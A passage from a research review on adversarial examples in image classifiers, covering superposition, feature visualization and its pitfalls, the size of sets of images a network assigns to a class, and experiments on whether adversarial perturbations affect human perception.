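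Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its non-robust features. He used the same kind of toy network but made 30 of the 100 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity he tried. With ordinary training, the network dropped none at the two highest levels of sparsity.

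The setup nearly guarantees this result. The strong features account for most of the average input's length, and the perturbations were a tenth of that length, so an attacker could change a weak feature by several times its largest possible value. The task also has no labels, so "non-robust" here means faint, and the experiment does not test features that help a classifier but are easy to reverse.

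Gorton and Lewis could not count features directly in real networks, so they measured how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed a layer's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. If a layer stores more features with more overlap, a few directions should capture less of its activity, making the reconstruction worse. They trained autoencoders on ResNet18 models that other researchers had made robust to varying degrees on ImageNet. At a given sparsity, the more robust models had lower reconstruction error.

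Gorton and Lewis say they know of no other change in the models that would explain this. But a robust model may ignore much of the fine detail in an image, which might make its activations simpler and easier to reconstruct regardless of the angles between its features. Shi and colleagues also object that no one has tested what else might affect the measure, which limits what can be inferred from it about feature counts and interference.

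A second measurement has a similar weakness. PGD raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, while a weaker, one-step attack raised it only to 128. The increase under PGD would be expected if attacks work by activating many interfering features, but the autoencoders learned from ordinary activations and might need more directions to describe any unusual ones.

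Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used autoencoders but got a different answer. They took each autoencoder feature's share $p_i$ of the total activity and computed an effective number of features,

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

If 100 features have equal shares, $F$ is 100, and it is lower if a few features dominate. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

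Adversarial training raised $F$ in some cases and lowered it in others. On simple tasks with two classes, $F$ grew to as much as double its original value, while on tasks with ten classes it fell by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and grew up to fourfold in the deepest ones. The growth disappeared when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width. They conclude that networks gain features as they become robust if they have spare capacity, and lose them otherwise.

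Bereska and colleagues regard this as evidence against the simple view that superposition causes vulnerability. It counts against the prediction that robustness always requires fewer features, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that interference matters, because a network could add features and still arrange them so that an attacker gains less from the overlaps. The two findings may be compatible, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and probably leaves a ResNet18 little capacity to spare. But autoencoders can split one feature into several or miss features, and Bereska's team recommends using the feature counts they produce only for comparisons. Neither group could change the amount of superposition in a real network without changing anything else. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that no one knows how common the mechanism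 is in ordinary deep networks.

### Reading a perturbation made of real features

The mechanism makes perturbations hard to interpret even where it is certain. In the five-class example, every input the attack changes is a real feature, because each is the evidence for some class. Someone who saw only the perturbation would notice that the evidence for class 2 rises most, and might conclude that the network uses it to recognize class 1.

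One unit of evidence for class 2 raises the network's score for class 1 by 0.31 and lowers its score for class 0 by 0.81. But it also raises the score for class 2 by 1, so on a natural input it mainly counts toward class 2. The network does not need this evidence to recognize class 1. On an input with evidence 1 for class 1 and 0.5 for class 2, class 1 leads by 0.35, and setting the evidence for class 2 to zero widens the lead to 0.69. The perturbation is made of real features, but its largest component, the evidence for class 2, does not drive the network's decisions about class 1 on natural inputs.

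Averaging the attacks toward class 1 over the four possible source classes gives input changes in proportion to 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81, so the evidence for class 1 now changes most. This may help explain why new networks can learn from perturbations with random targets even if single perturbations look unrelated to the target, since some of the interference cancels out over many images. Gorton and Lewis similarly suggest that attacks encode interfering combinations of useful circuits, though they did not test this by retraining.

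Averaging cannot explain the fixed-target result, however. In that dataset, every perturbation toward a given class starts from the same source class, so the interference never cancels. If each class is perturbed toward the next one around the pentagon, the perturbations labeled "class 1" always contain more evidence for class 2 than for class 1. A new network that learned from the perturbations alone would then tend to label clean examples of class 2 as class 1. If each class is instead perturbed toward the class two places away, evidence for the target rises most, and the new network could learn the correct classes. So when features overlap, what a new network learns from a fixed-target set can depend on how the attacked network happened to arrange its directions.

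## Images optimized to excite a neuron or a class

A perturbation can make only a small change to an existing photograph, so it can show only a little of what a model responds to. In feature visualization, researchers instead start from random noise and change the pixels freely until the image strongly excites one neuron or one channel (a set of neurons that apply the same filter at every position), or produces a high score for one class. They hope the finished image will show what that part of the network detects.

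### The search and its noise

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) states the objective for a unit with activation $f(x)$, together with the update that pursues it:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}.$$

The network's weights stay fixed, and each step of size $\eta$ moves the image in the direction that raises the activation. If $f$ is the score for a class, the procedure is a targeted attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

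Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) compared two choices of $f$ in *Feature Visualization*, using GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1), a classifier trained on ImageNet. One was a class's raw score, and the other was its probability, which also depends on the scores of all the other classes. Often the easiest way to raise a probability is to lower the competing scores, so an image optimized for "cat" may mostly contain evidence against dogs. Raw scores gave better-looking images, although they note that this may be because probabilities are harder to optimize.

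With either objective, the plain search produces fine, meaningless patterns that strongly excite the unit. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit detects usually appears too, but noise dominates the image. Olah and colleagues consider these patterns closely related to adversarial examples. They trace part of the noise to the many layers that move their filters several pixels at a time or pool neighboring values, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Some of the texture in such an image therefore reflects how the layers connect rather than what the network learned.

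### What a regularizer adds

To get readable pictures, researchers add a regularizer, a penalty or constraint that steers the search toward more natural images. One kind penalizes differences between neighboring pixels or blurs the image at every step, which suppresses noise but also real edges. Another randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image before each step, so only patterns that survive these changes build up. A third limits the search to images that a separate network, trained on real photographs, can generate.

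For most of their own pictures, Olah and his co-authors ran 2,560 optimization steps with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and small changes of scale. They also described the image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, which slowed the growth of fine detail. They could not tell whether this last change only speeds up the optimization or also acts as a regularizer.

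Methods for generating images that excite a unit, such as a neuron or a class output, differ in how strongly they regularize the search. With no regularization, the search returns adversarial examples. Stronger regularization gives more realistic images, but they are more likely to include things that merely accompany what the unit responds to. At the extreme, the method amounts to searching the dataset for photographs that excite the unit.

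A small calculation shows why. Suppose that a unit's activation is $w \cdot x$ and that natural images vary around zero with covariance $\Sigma$. Without a regularizer, a search that starts from a blank image moves along $w$. A regularizer that penalizes images for being improbable under a normal distribution with that covariance changes the problem to

$$\max_x \; w \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x, \qquad \text{with solution } x^* = \Sigma w.$$

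Suppose the unit gives equal weight to a dog's eye and to a faint, fine-grained pattern, and no weight to the rest of the face. In natural images, the eye and the rest of the face each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The fine pattern has variance 0.01 and is independent of both.

| Part of the image | Amount without a regularizer | Amount with the regularizer | Share of the unit's variation on natural images |
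|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| Rest of the face | 0 | 0.9 | 0% |
| Fine pattern | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |

Without the regularizer, the fine pattern is as prominent in the picture as the eye, although it hardly matters on natural images. With the regularizer, the picture shows most of a face that the unit ignores. Someone expecting a dog detector would find the second picture convincing and wrongly conclude that the unit responds to the face. A regularizer makes the picture readable by supplying what people expect to see, so readability is poor evidence that the interpretation is right. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that, for networks trained on photographs, it may be unclear what came from the model and what came from the regularizer.

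A single optimized image can also show only one of several things that excite a unit. One unit, for example, responded to cats, foxes and cars. For another, the optimized image suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. When the team optimized several images together and rewarded them for differing from one another, some had no eyes, and the common feature seemed to be fur texture. Photographs that excited the unit supported this reading, including one of a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. The photographs were an important check because rewarding difference can itself introduce irrelevant details, such as eyes.

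Later methods have moved further toward realism. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report in *VITAL* that existing methods still often produce repetitive or unrecognizable pictures. They instead optimize an image until the distribution of its features matches that of real images. This makes the pictures easier to understand, but it also adds more information about what real images contain, so it does not remove the risk illustrated by the dog's face.

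### Pictures from robust models

Robust models yield recognizable pictures without a regularizer. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained robust and standard versions of ResNet-50 and searched for images that maximized single activations in the last layer before the output. With the robust network, maximizing a given activation produced the same recognizable concept, such as stripes or red limbs, whether the search began from noise or from various photographs. The concept also appeared in the test photographs that excited that activation most. With the standard network, the results were usually meaningless or still looked like the starting image. Random shifts and rotations improved the standard network's pictures, but they remained much harder to recognize than the robust network's.

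The same contrast appeared when the researchers changed one image until its activations matched those of another, as in the construction of the robust and non-robust datasets. The changed image came to resemble the second one only with the robust network. Images made this way are now often called model metamers.

Engstrom and colleagues argue that their visualizations are fully based on the model because no regularizer interferes. That is true of the search, but they also describe adversarial training as a way to give a model human expectations. People choose perturbations that humans do not notice and train the model to ignore them, which puts human expectations into its weights. The visualizations may be faithful to the robust model, but an ordinary model trained on the same photographs has different weights.

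Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generated whole images of a chosen class by running a targeted PGD attack on a robust classifier. They drew the starting image from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real training images of the class, so it already had typical colors and a rough layout. Some of the realism therefore came from the starting image rather than the classifier.

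Santurkar and colleagues compared their ImageNet pictures with those from BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. On the Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently and the labels are varied, their pictures scored 259, BigGAN's 233 and real training images 332. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower, their pictures did much worse, scoring 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4. They explain the difference by noting that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer to the classifier that computes the Inception Score. A picture that looks like a cat to a person may therefore contain patterns that only classifiers respond to.

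When the researchers trained a robust classifier only to tell horses from zebras and used it to turn one animal into the other, some versions changed the background instead of the animal. The background apparently provided enough evidence for this simple task. These failed images pointed to a cue that the researchers had not intended, and swapping backgrounds in real photographs could test whether the classifier relied on it.

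How much these pictures reveal about ordinary models depends on why robust models produce clear ones. *MAGIC* (2022) cites two competing explanations. Adversarial training may make a network learn more high-level features, or it may keep the gradients closer to the surface on which natural images lie. If the features differ, the pictures may show features that an ordinary network lacks. If mainly the gradients differ, the two networks may share many features, and the robust one is just easier to visualize.

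There is some evidence that robust and ordinary networks share features, since Springer and his co-authors found that an ordinary network can classify most images rebuilt from a slightly robust network's features. But robust networks also discard useful information. Santurkar's robust ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate, far below an ordinary ResNet-50. Its pictures can suggest features to look for in an ordinary network, but they will leave out the fragile features that may account for part of the ordinary network's accuracy.

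### Can people predict a unit's response?

If a visualization explains a unit, a person who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit responds to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on Inception-V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed participants nine reference images that strongly excite a channel and nine that excite it least. These were either visualizations made with Olah's method or photographs from the dataset. The participants then saw two new photographs, one that excites the channel strongly and one that excites it very weakly, and had to pick the strong one.

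The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with visualizations and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Without reference images, they were close to chance, so the visualizations conveyed some information. Photographs conveyed more, and correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds faster with them. A second experiment with 23 people found a larger gap, with 72% accuracy for visualizations and 91% for photographs. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to about 65% for a visualization and 73% for a photograph.

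Borowski and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Participants with experience of such networks did no better than those without it. Channels picked for their clear visualizations gave slightly better results than random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were also photographs, but the researchers reply that the purpose of the explanation is to predict responses to natural images. A more serious limit is that they chose test images from the two extremes of each channel's range, so a person can pass the test with a rough idea of what the channel detects.

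The main argument for optimized images is that they separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely correlates with the response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different area. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more.

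The participants were 323 online workers, who each saw one type of reference image, and two of the researchers, who took the test in every condition. The table gives the online workers' accuracy.

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Visualizations | about 68% |
| Photographs, plain or blurred outside the key region, or mixed with visualizations | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The visualizations helped a little, but no more than photographs did. The eight-point gain over having no reference images looks small compared with what simple rules achieve. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible scores 63%, and so does always choosing the one in which the square covers a less varied area. Carelessness does not explain the result, because Zimmermann and colleagues excluded workers who failed attention checks, and the two researchers who took the test scored only 1 to 6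 points higher.

The covering squares limit what the test can detect. All were 90 pixels wide, and one that hides a dog's eye will often hide much of the face. Someone who knew that a unit responds to the eye alone would then have little advantage over someone who thought it responds to the whole face. Visualizations did not help people predict the effects of this fairly coarse change, but they might help with finer ones. Accuracy also varied widely between units, from below chance for one to very high for a few, so the average is a poor guide to any particular visualization.

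### Networks built to give misleading pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualization can be completely unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. They began with a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to donuts. They added a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for synthetic ones, and connected them to a new unit:

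$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max(0,\; F + kE - k).$$

The constant $k$ is larger than any activation of $D$ or $F$. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first term is zero, the second equals $F$, and the unit responds to feathers. During visualization, $E = 0$, so the first term equals $D$, the second is zero, and the search produces a donut. The classifier can easily distinguish the two cases because the search starts from noise and never produces an image that looks like a photograph. It was correct on 99.49% of new images.

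They added this circuit to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1 and rearranged all the visualizations so that each unit displayed another unit's picture. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make units display the Mona Lisa by replacing $D$ with a filter fixed to a chosen pattern.

Their second method needs no classifier and instead relies on visualizations exciting units far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added extra units to a layer of ResNet-50, with thresholds just above the highest activation observed on natural images. These units stay inactive on photographs but control the result of a visualization. The visualizations of all 512 units in the layer then looked nearly the same, while the network's accuracy did not change.

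In both networks, the altered units are sensitive to patterns that they do not use on natural images. Someone could use the same trick to hide a model's behavior from an inspector, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualizations are unreliable for auditing a model that somebody else trained. But they changed these networks deliberately, so the experiments do not show how often ordinary training produces a similar mismatch.

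### Do synthetic and natural images take the same path?

To study ordinary networks, the researchers compared the activations that different images cause in each layer. If a visualization of the class "cat" explains how Inception-V1 recognizes cats, it should excite many of the same units as photographs of cats on the way to the last layer. The researchers measured the similarity of two images with a rank correlation, which is high when the same units are relatively active for both, and rescaled it so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

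In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity between visualizations and photographs of the same class was close to 0. A synthetic cat resembled a photographed cat about as little as a photographed airplane did. The similarity rose in the last third of the network, near the output that the search had maximized. The team concludes that visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. The gap extended into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. A gap only in the earliest layers might have been harmless, since a picture can show a cat in unusual colors.

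The result is strong evidence that the images are unusual inputs, but it does not settle whether the network relies on different features to classify them as "cat". The correlation covers all the activity in a layer, including responses to the background. Photographs of one class often share a setting, such as the sky behind airplanes, which raises the correlation between them. A visualization that isolated the animal would lack this shared background, so its correlation with the photographs would be lower even if it showed the right features. Removing the backgrounds could address this, as could comparing only the units whose removal lowers the network's score for cats in photographs.

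### What a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a perfect visualization could guarantee. Suppose a user knows which images excite a unit most and least, along with the activation for each, and wants to predict the activation $f(x)$ for any other image. Guessing the midpoint between the two known activations is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method of predicting from the two images can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general, because for any unit there is another with the same two images and activations on which the method's error is at least half the range. They also prove that no method can reliably tell whether an activation is nearer to the top or the bottom of the range.

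Assuming that the unit is simple helps surprisingly little. Take two units that each look at two pixels with values between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad g(x) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2.$$

Suppose two neurons each compute a weighted sum of two pixels whose values range from 0 to 1. The first neuron has weights 0.9 and 0.1, and the second has weights 0.1 and 0.9. Both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are 1 and their minimum of 0 when both are 0, so their visualizations are identical. If only the first pixel is 1, however, their activations are 0.9 and 0.1. The visualizations show the sign of each weight but not its size, so they cannot show which pixel matters more. Of the types of function considered, only constants and straight lines in a single input always allow exact prediction of the activation from the visualizations.

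These theorems prove that a misleading unit with the same visualization exists, but not that training is likely to produce one. The 82% accuracy in Borowski's experiment suggests that visualizations are often informative about real units, at least at the extremes. The argument also applies to the photographs that excite a unit most, since two units can share their top five and differ on everything else. Such photographs pass the path test because they are natural images, but Geirhos and his co-authors note that someone could also manipulate which ones rank highest.

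They recommend using visualizations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining them with other methods. Researchers who use optimized patches to search for planted flaws treat the pictures similarly, as leads that a person still has to check.

### Sampling everything a network calls a cat

A visualization gives one image, or a handful, from all those that would produce the same response. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the whole set. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as every image to which the network assigns that class with high confidence:

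$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of values in an image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To sample from the set, they start with an image of random values. They then use gradient ascent to raise the probability of the class, keeping the values between 0 and 1, and stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times.

Their main measure of the set's size is the participation ratio. Let $\lambda_j$ be the variance of the samples along each of their principal directions, the directions in which a collection of images varies most, next most and so on. Then

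$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if the images vary along only one direction and $D$ if they vary equally along all $D$ directions. The researchers used a second measure based on the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbors. It gives only a lower bound for the sampled images, since a reliable estimate would need far more samples.

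They applied the same method to CLIP, a model trained to match images with descriptions. They replaced the class probability with the similarity between the image and a text, which they required to be at least 0.6. Ordinary photographs of cats score only about 0.3 with a description such as "an image of a cat", and random noise scores about 0.25. The table gives participation ratios.

| Model and target | Values per image | Sampled images | Natural images |
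|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 classes | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet classes | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images, descriptions of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images, a string of random letters | 150,528 | over 135,000 | none exist |

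On the second measure, natural CIFAR-10 images have about 20 dimensions, while the standard network's samples, which look like noise to a person, have at least 500. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The string of random letters is the most informative control for someone interpreting a model. Searching for images that match it succeeds and gives a set as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom", so the existence of an optimized image, even one with a very high score, is not evidence that the model has a concept behind the target.

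A network's output changes continuously with the pixels, so any image above the threshold stays above it after any small enough change. The set of such images therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in every network, and the participation ratio measures only how the samples spread. That spread depends partly on where the search begins. A million images of pure random noise, with no optimization, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the 3,060 reported for the standard network. The standard network's figure mostly reflects the starting noise, which the search hardly had to alter.

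The second fact means that images classified as cats with high confidence lie close to almost any random image, and the same is true of the other classes. CLIP's figure for small images is lower than the figure for pure noise, so the search must have changed these images more noticeably, but they still varied in most directions.

### Eighteen networks of differing robustness

Salvatore and his co-authors propose that the size of these sets causes adversarial examples. If the images a network calls "cat" spread through nearly the whole space, every photograph of a dog is close to one of them. They illustrate this with a simple geometric model in which the set is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions. The part of the expected squared distance that comes from the missing dimensions is

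$$\frac{D-d}{6}.$$

The total distance also depends on the ellipsoid's size. In a CIFAR-10 simulation, the squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 when the ellipsoid had few dimensions to about 50 when it had all 3,072. The squared distance between two random points is about 512.

They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, from an ordinary one with no accuracy under attack to some of the most robust available. The more robust networks had smaller participation ratios, down to about 250, and the search had to move further from the starting noise to reach the threshold. They found the same trends in ImageNet networks. For CIFAR-10, distances measured from photographs closely followed those measured from noise, so the results are relevant to attacks.

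This is a correlation between networks that also differ in other ways, and part of it follows from what robustness means. In a robust network, other classes are far from each correctly classified photograph, so its sets should be further away. The confidence threshold also affects networks differently. Robust networks typically assign only 60–70% confidence to CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly, so many photographs of cats fall outside their set for "cat". The search has to find images to which the network assigns higher confidence than it does to most photographs, which may be one reason the samples vary less.

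The paper also uses the result to argue that non-robust features are not the only cause of adversarial examples, because the whole set would not shrink if robust networks just ignored certain features. This argument has some merit, since an image can vary freely along a feature that a network ignores. But a network that drops some features may also need more of the remaining ones to become confident, which could make the samples more alike.

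Most samples from robust networks still look like noise. One network had 43% accuracy under attack, but its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and none of the samples shown was recognizable. Recognizable animals appeared only in the most robust networks, for the classes with the smallest ratios. In a network with 71% accuracy under attack, examples of a horse, a dog and a deer came from sets with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Even in robust networks, the samples' main directions of variation overlap with those of natural images only slightly more than expected by chance.

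These samples look much less natural than the pictures by Engstrom and Santurkar. The networks, image sizes and search methods all differ. Salvatore's team starts from uniform noise and stops at the first image that passes the threshold, whereas Santurkar's starts from the typical colors and layout of the class. The two sets of pictures give very different impressions of what robust models have learned.

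A single optimized image is therefore a poor sample of the images a network classifies as cats. The set of such images extends in thousands of directions, and the starting image, stopping rule and regularizer determine which point in it the search reaches. A larger random sample would represent the set better, but it would be mostly noise that never appears in ordinary use. Photographs of cats occupy a tiny part of the same space, and a network may classify them using features that hardly appear in a typical sample.

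## Experiments with human observers

The claim that models use features people do not notice is partly a claim about people. Experiments show that people respond weakly to some of the perturbations that fool ordinary networks, and strongly to perturbations made with robust networks, though much of the field assumes that perturbations within the usual budgets do not affect human judgment.

### Brief glimpses

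Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, suspected that perturbations might affect people who had little time to look. They attacked ten classifiers at once, each with an added first layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. Their 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, then a rapid series of random patterns, and then chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". The attack changed each pixel by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, four times the common limit of 8. The change was visible, but people with unlimited time usually still named the right animal.

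Any noise makes a picture harder to recognize, so the researchers also showed pictures with the perturbation turned upside down. Flipping the perturbation keeps its strength and texture but almost eliminates its effect on networks. People made more errors with the upright perturbation. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment with the same design and number of participants, and estimate the difference in error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points.

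A flipped perturbation doesn't line up with the picture, though, so it may hide less of the animal than an upright one. When 50 other people did the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, they were still wrong 13.5% of the time with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that hidden details may explain part of the original effect.

Another test by Elsayed and colleagues avoids this problem. They took pictures that fitted neither label, such as an airplane, perturbed them toward "cat" or "dog" by up to 40 levels, and made people choose between the two labels. Participants picked the target label more often than chance. The same happened when the choice was between "spider" and "snake" or between "broccoli" and "cabbage". Hiding parts of an airplane would not make it look more like a dog than a cat, so the perturbations must contain something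 that people can use to choose between the labels.

Experimenters kept the exposure short partly to leave the brain little time for feedback, which should make human vision more like a network that processes a picture in a single pass. That assumption now looks doubtful, because people and networks find different pictures difficult, and Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) conclude in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* that the disagreement arises before later stages such as memory.

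### Guessing a machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, mostly used "fooling images", patterns that resemble no object but that a network labels with confidence. They asked about 200 people in each experiment to guess the network's label and reported how many did better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate the average agreement between people's guesses and the network's labels.

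| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Network's label among 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Match a label to one of 8 static-like images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Network's misreading of an altered digit | 89% | 16% | 11% |

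With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted people with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the network under this rule. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on as many as half the pictures.

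An average of 10% is still almost five times chance. Dujmović and his co-authors attribute the excess to a few patterns that look like the object the network named, such as a chain-link fence, and to others that share a color or curve with it. They tested this by showing people ten of the patterns, each with the network's label and three alternatives. In the difficult version, the alternatives for an orange curve that the network called a volcano were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Across the ten patterns, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time in this version, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random. The researchers picked the difficult alternatives by eye, so 28.5% shows how far agreement can fall and is not a typical value. The network, however, was over 99% confident in its labels with all 1,000 available.

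People can also guess a label without seeing the object in the image. They can work out that a yellow blob suits "bagel" better than "pinwheel" even if the blob doesn't look like a bagel. Similarly, people could pass the prediction tests with feature visualizations using only a rough idea of what a unit responds to.

Agreement between networks predicted human perception poorly. Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 patterns that ten networks labeled confidently and mostly alike. When the choices included similar-looking alternatives, a person and a network chose the same label only about 10% of the time, while two networks did so more than 90% of the time. People performed at chance on every noise-like image that the team optimized itself.

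### Small shifts in unhurried choices

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether perturbations of the size security researchers use, 2 to 16 brightness levels per pixel, affect people's judgments. In each of three experiments, about 390 people viewed two nearly identical versions of a photograph side by side for as long as they liked, then chose the one that looked more like a given class. Both versions showed the same object, so people could not use the object itself to choose between them.

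The most convincing experiment perturbed two copies of an unrelated photograph, one toward a class such as "cat" and the other toward a class such as "truck". In some blocks of trials, participants chose which copy was more like a cat, and in others, which was more like a truck. Someone who preferred the sharper or less distorted copy would give the same answer to both questions, but participants' choices shifted with the question. On average, they chose the copy perturbed toward the class in question 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In the other experiments, the second copy had either a perturbation away from the class or a mirror image of the first perturbation, and the results were similar.

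At 2 brightness levels, people chose the favored copy 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. People may have been slightly biased on every choice, or they may have noticed something useful on 4% of trials and guessed on the rest. The average cannot show which was true of any individual viewer. The researchers found no sign that a few unusual pictures produced the effect.

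They conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. Their results rule out the claim that people cannot respond to such perturbations at all, but they do not show that people and networks respond to the same feature. A perturbation toward "cat" changes many things at once. It might add faint strokes along an edge that look a little like fur to a person, together with a fine pattern that causes most of the network's response. The person and the network would then both be more likely to choose "cat", but for different reasons.

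Some evidence suggests that people respond to visible structure in the perturbations. In a further experiment with 396 people, Veerabadran's team compared perturbations from a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the picture, with those from a self-attention network, which can combine information from distant parts. People found the self-attention versions more like the target class. Those perturbations contained stronger edges, and differences in edge strength weakly predicted which picture people chose (correlation 0.16). Identifying the feature that people and networks share would require adding or removing the edges separately and testing both groups.

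People may not rely on a feature even if they share it with a model. The experiment removes every other reason to prefer one picture, whereas a person looking at a real cat can see its whole body. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, asks whether people would use such features to categorize things even if they could recognize them. These experiments provide no evidence that people normally do, and none tested for reliance by removing the faint patterns from ordinary photographs.

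### Perturbations made with robust models

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much larger effects by changing the model that generated the perturbations. They used several versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and the others adversarially trained with different perturbation budgets. Their 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories.

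The largest perturbations in the main comparison had an $\ell_2$ length of 30, less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a picture, a perturbation of this length changes each value by about 20 brightness levels. Random noise of this size hardly affects recognition, and perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect either. When the perturbations came from a network trained at a budget of 3, people chose something other than the original animal about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

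As a control, the researchers blended in part of a real photograph of the target category, within the same limit on perturbation size. This did not make people more likely to choose that category, so the robust network's perturbations were unusually effective for their size. The effect changed little between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, so it does not depend on brief viewing. People still needed perturbations about twice as large as a second robust network did for the same amount of disruption.

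If a dog now looks like a bird to most people, the picture is no longer an adversarial example in the usual sense. The result shows that adversarial training leads a network to use features that also matter to people, as the recognizable pictures from robust models suggested. It is not evidence that people share the hidden features of ordinary networks.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, found a similar contrast in models that predict activity in the human visual system. They fitted networks to existing brain scans of four people, then perturbed images to change the predicted responses. Perturbations from ordinary networks mostly failed to transfer to other fitted models, while those from robust networks transferred and changed the images in meaningful ways. The study measured only predicted responses, so it doesn't show whether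 the perturbations would alter real brain activity.

### Where robust models and people disagree

Perturbations could transfer from robust models to people even if models and people draw the boundaries between categories in different places. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested for such a difference with pictures that made two robust classifiers disagree. They searched for inputs to BigGAN, an image generator, that produced pictures the two classifiers confidently labeled differently, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

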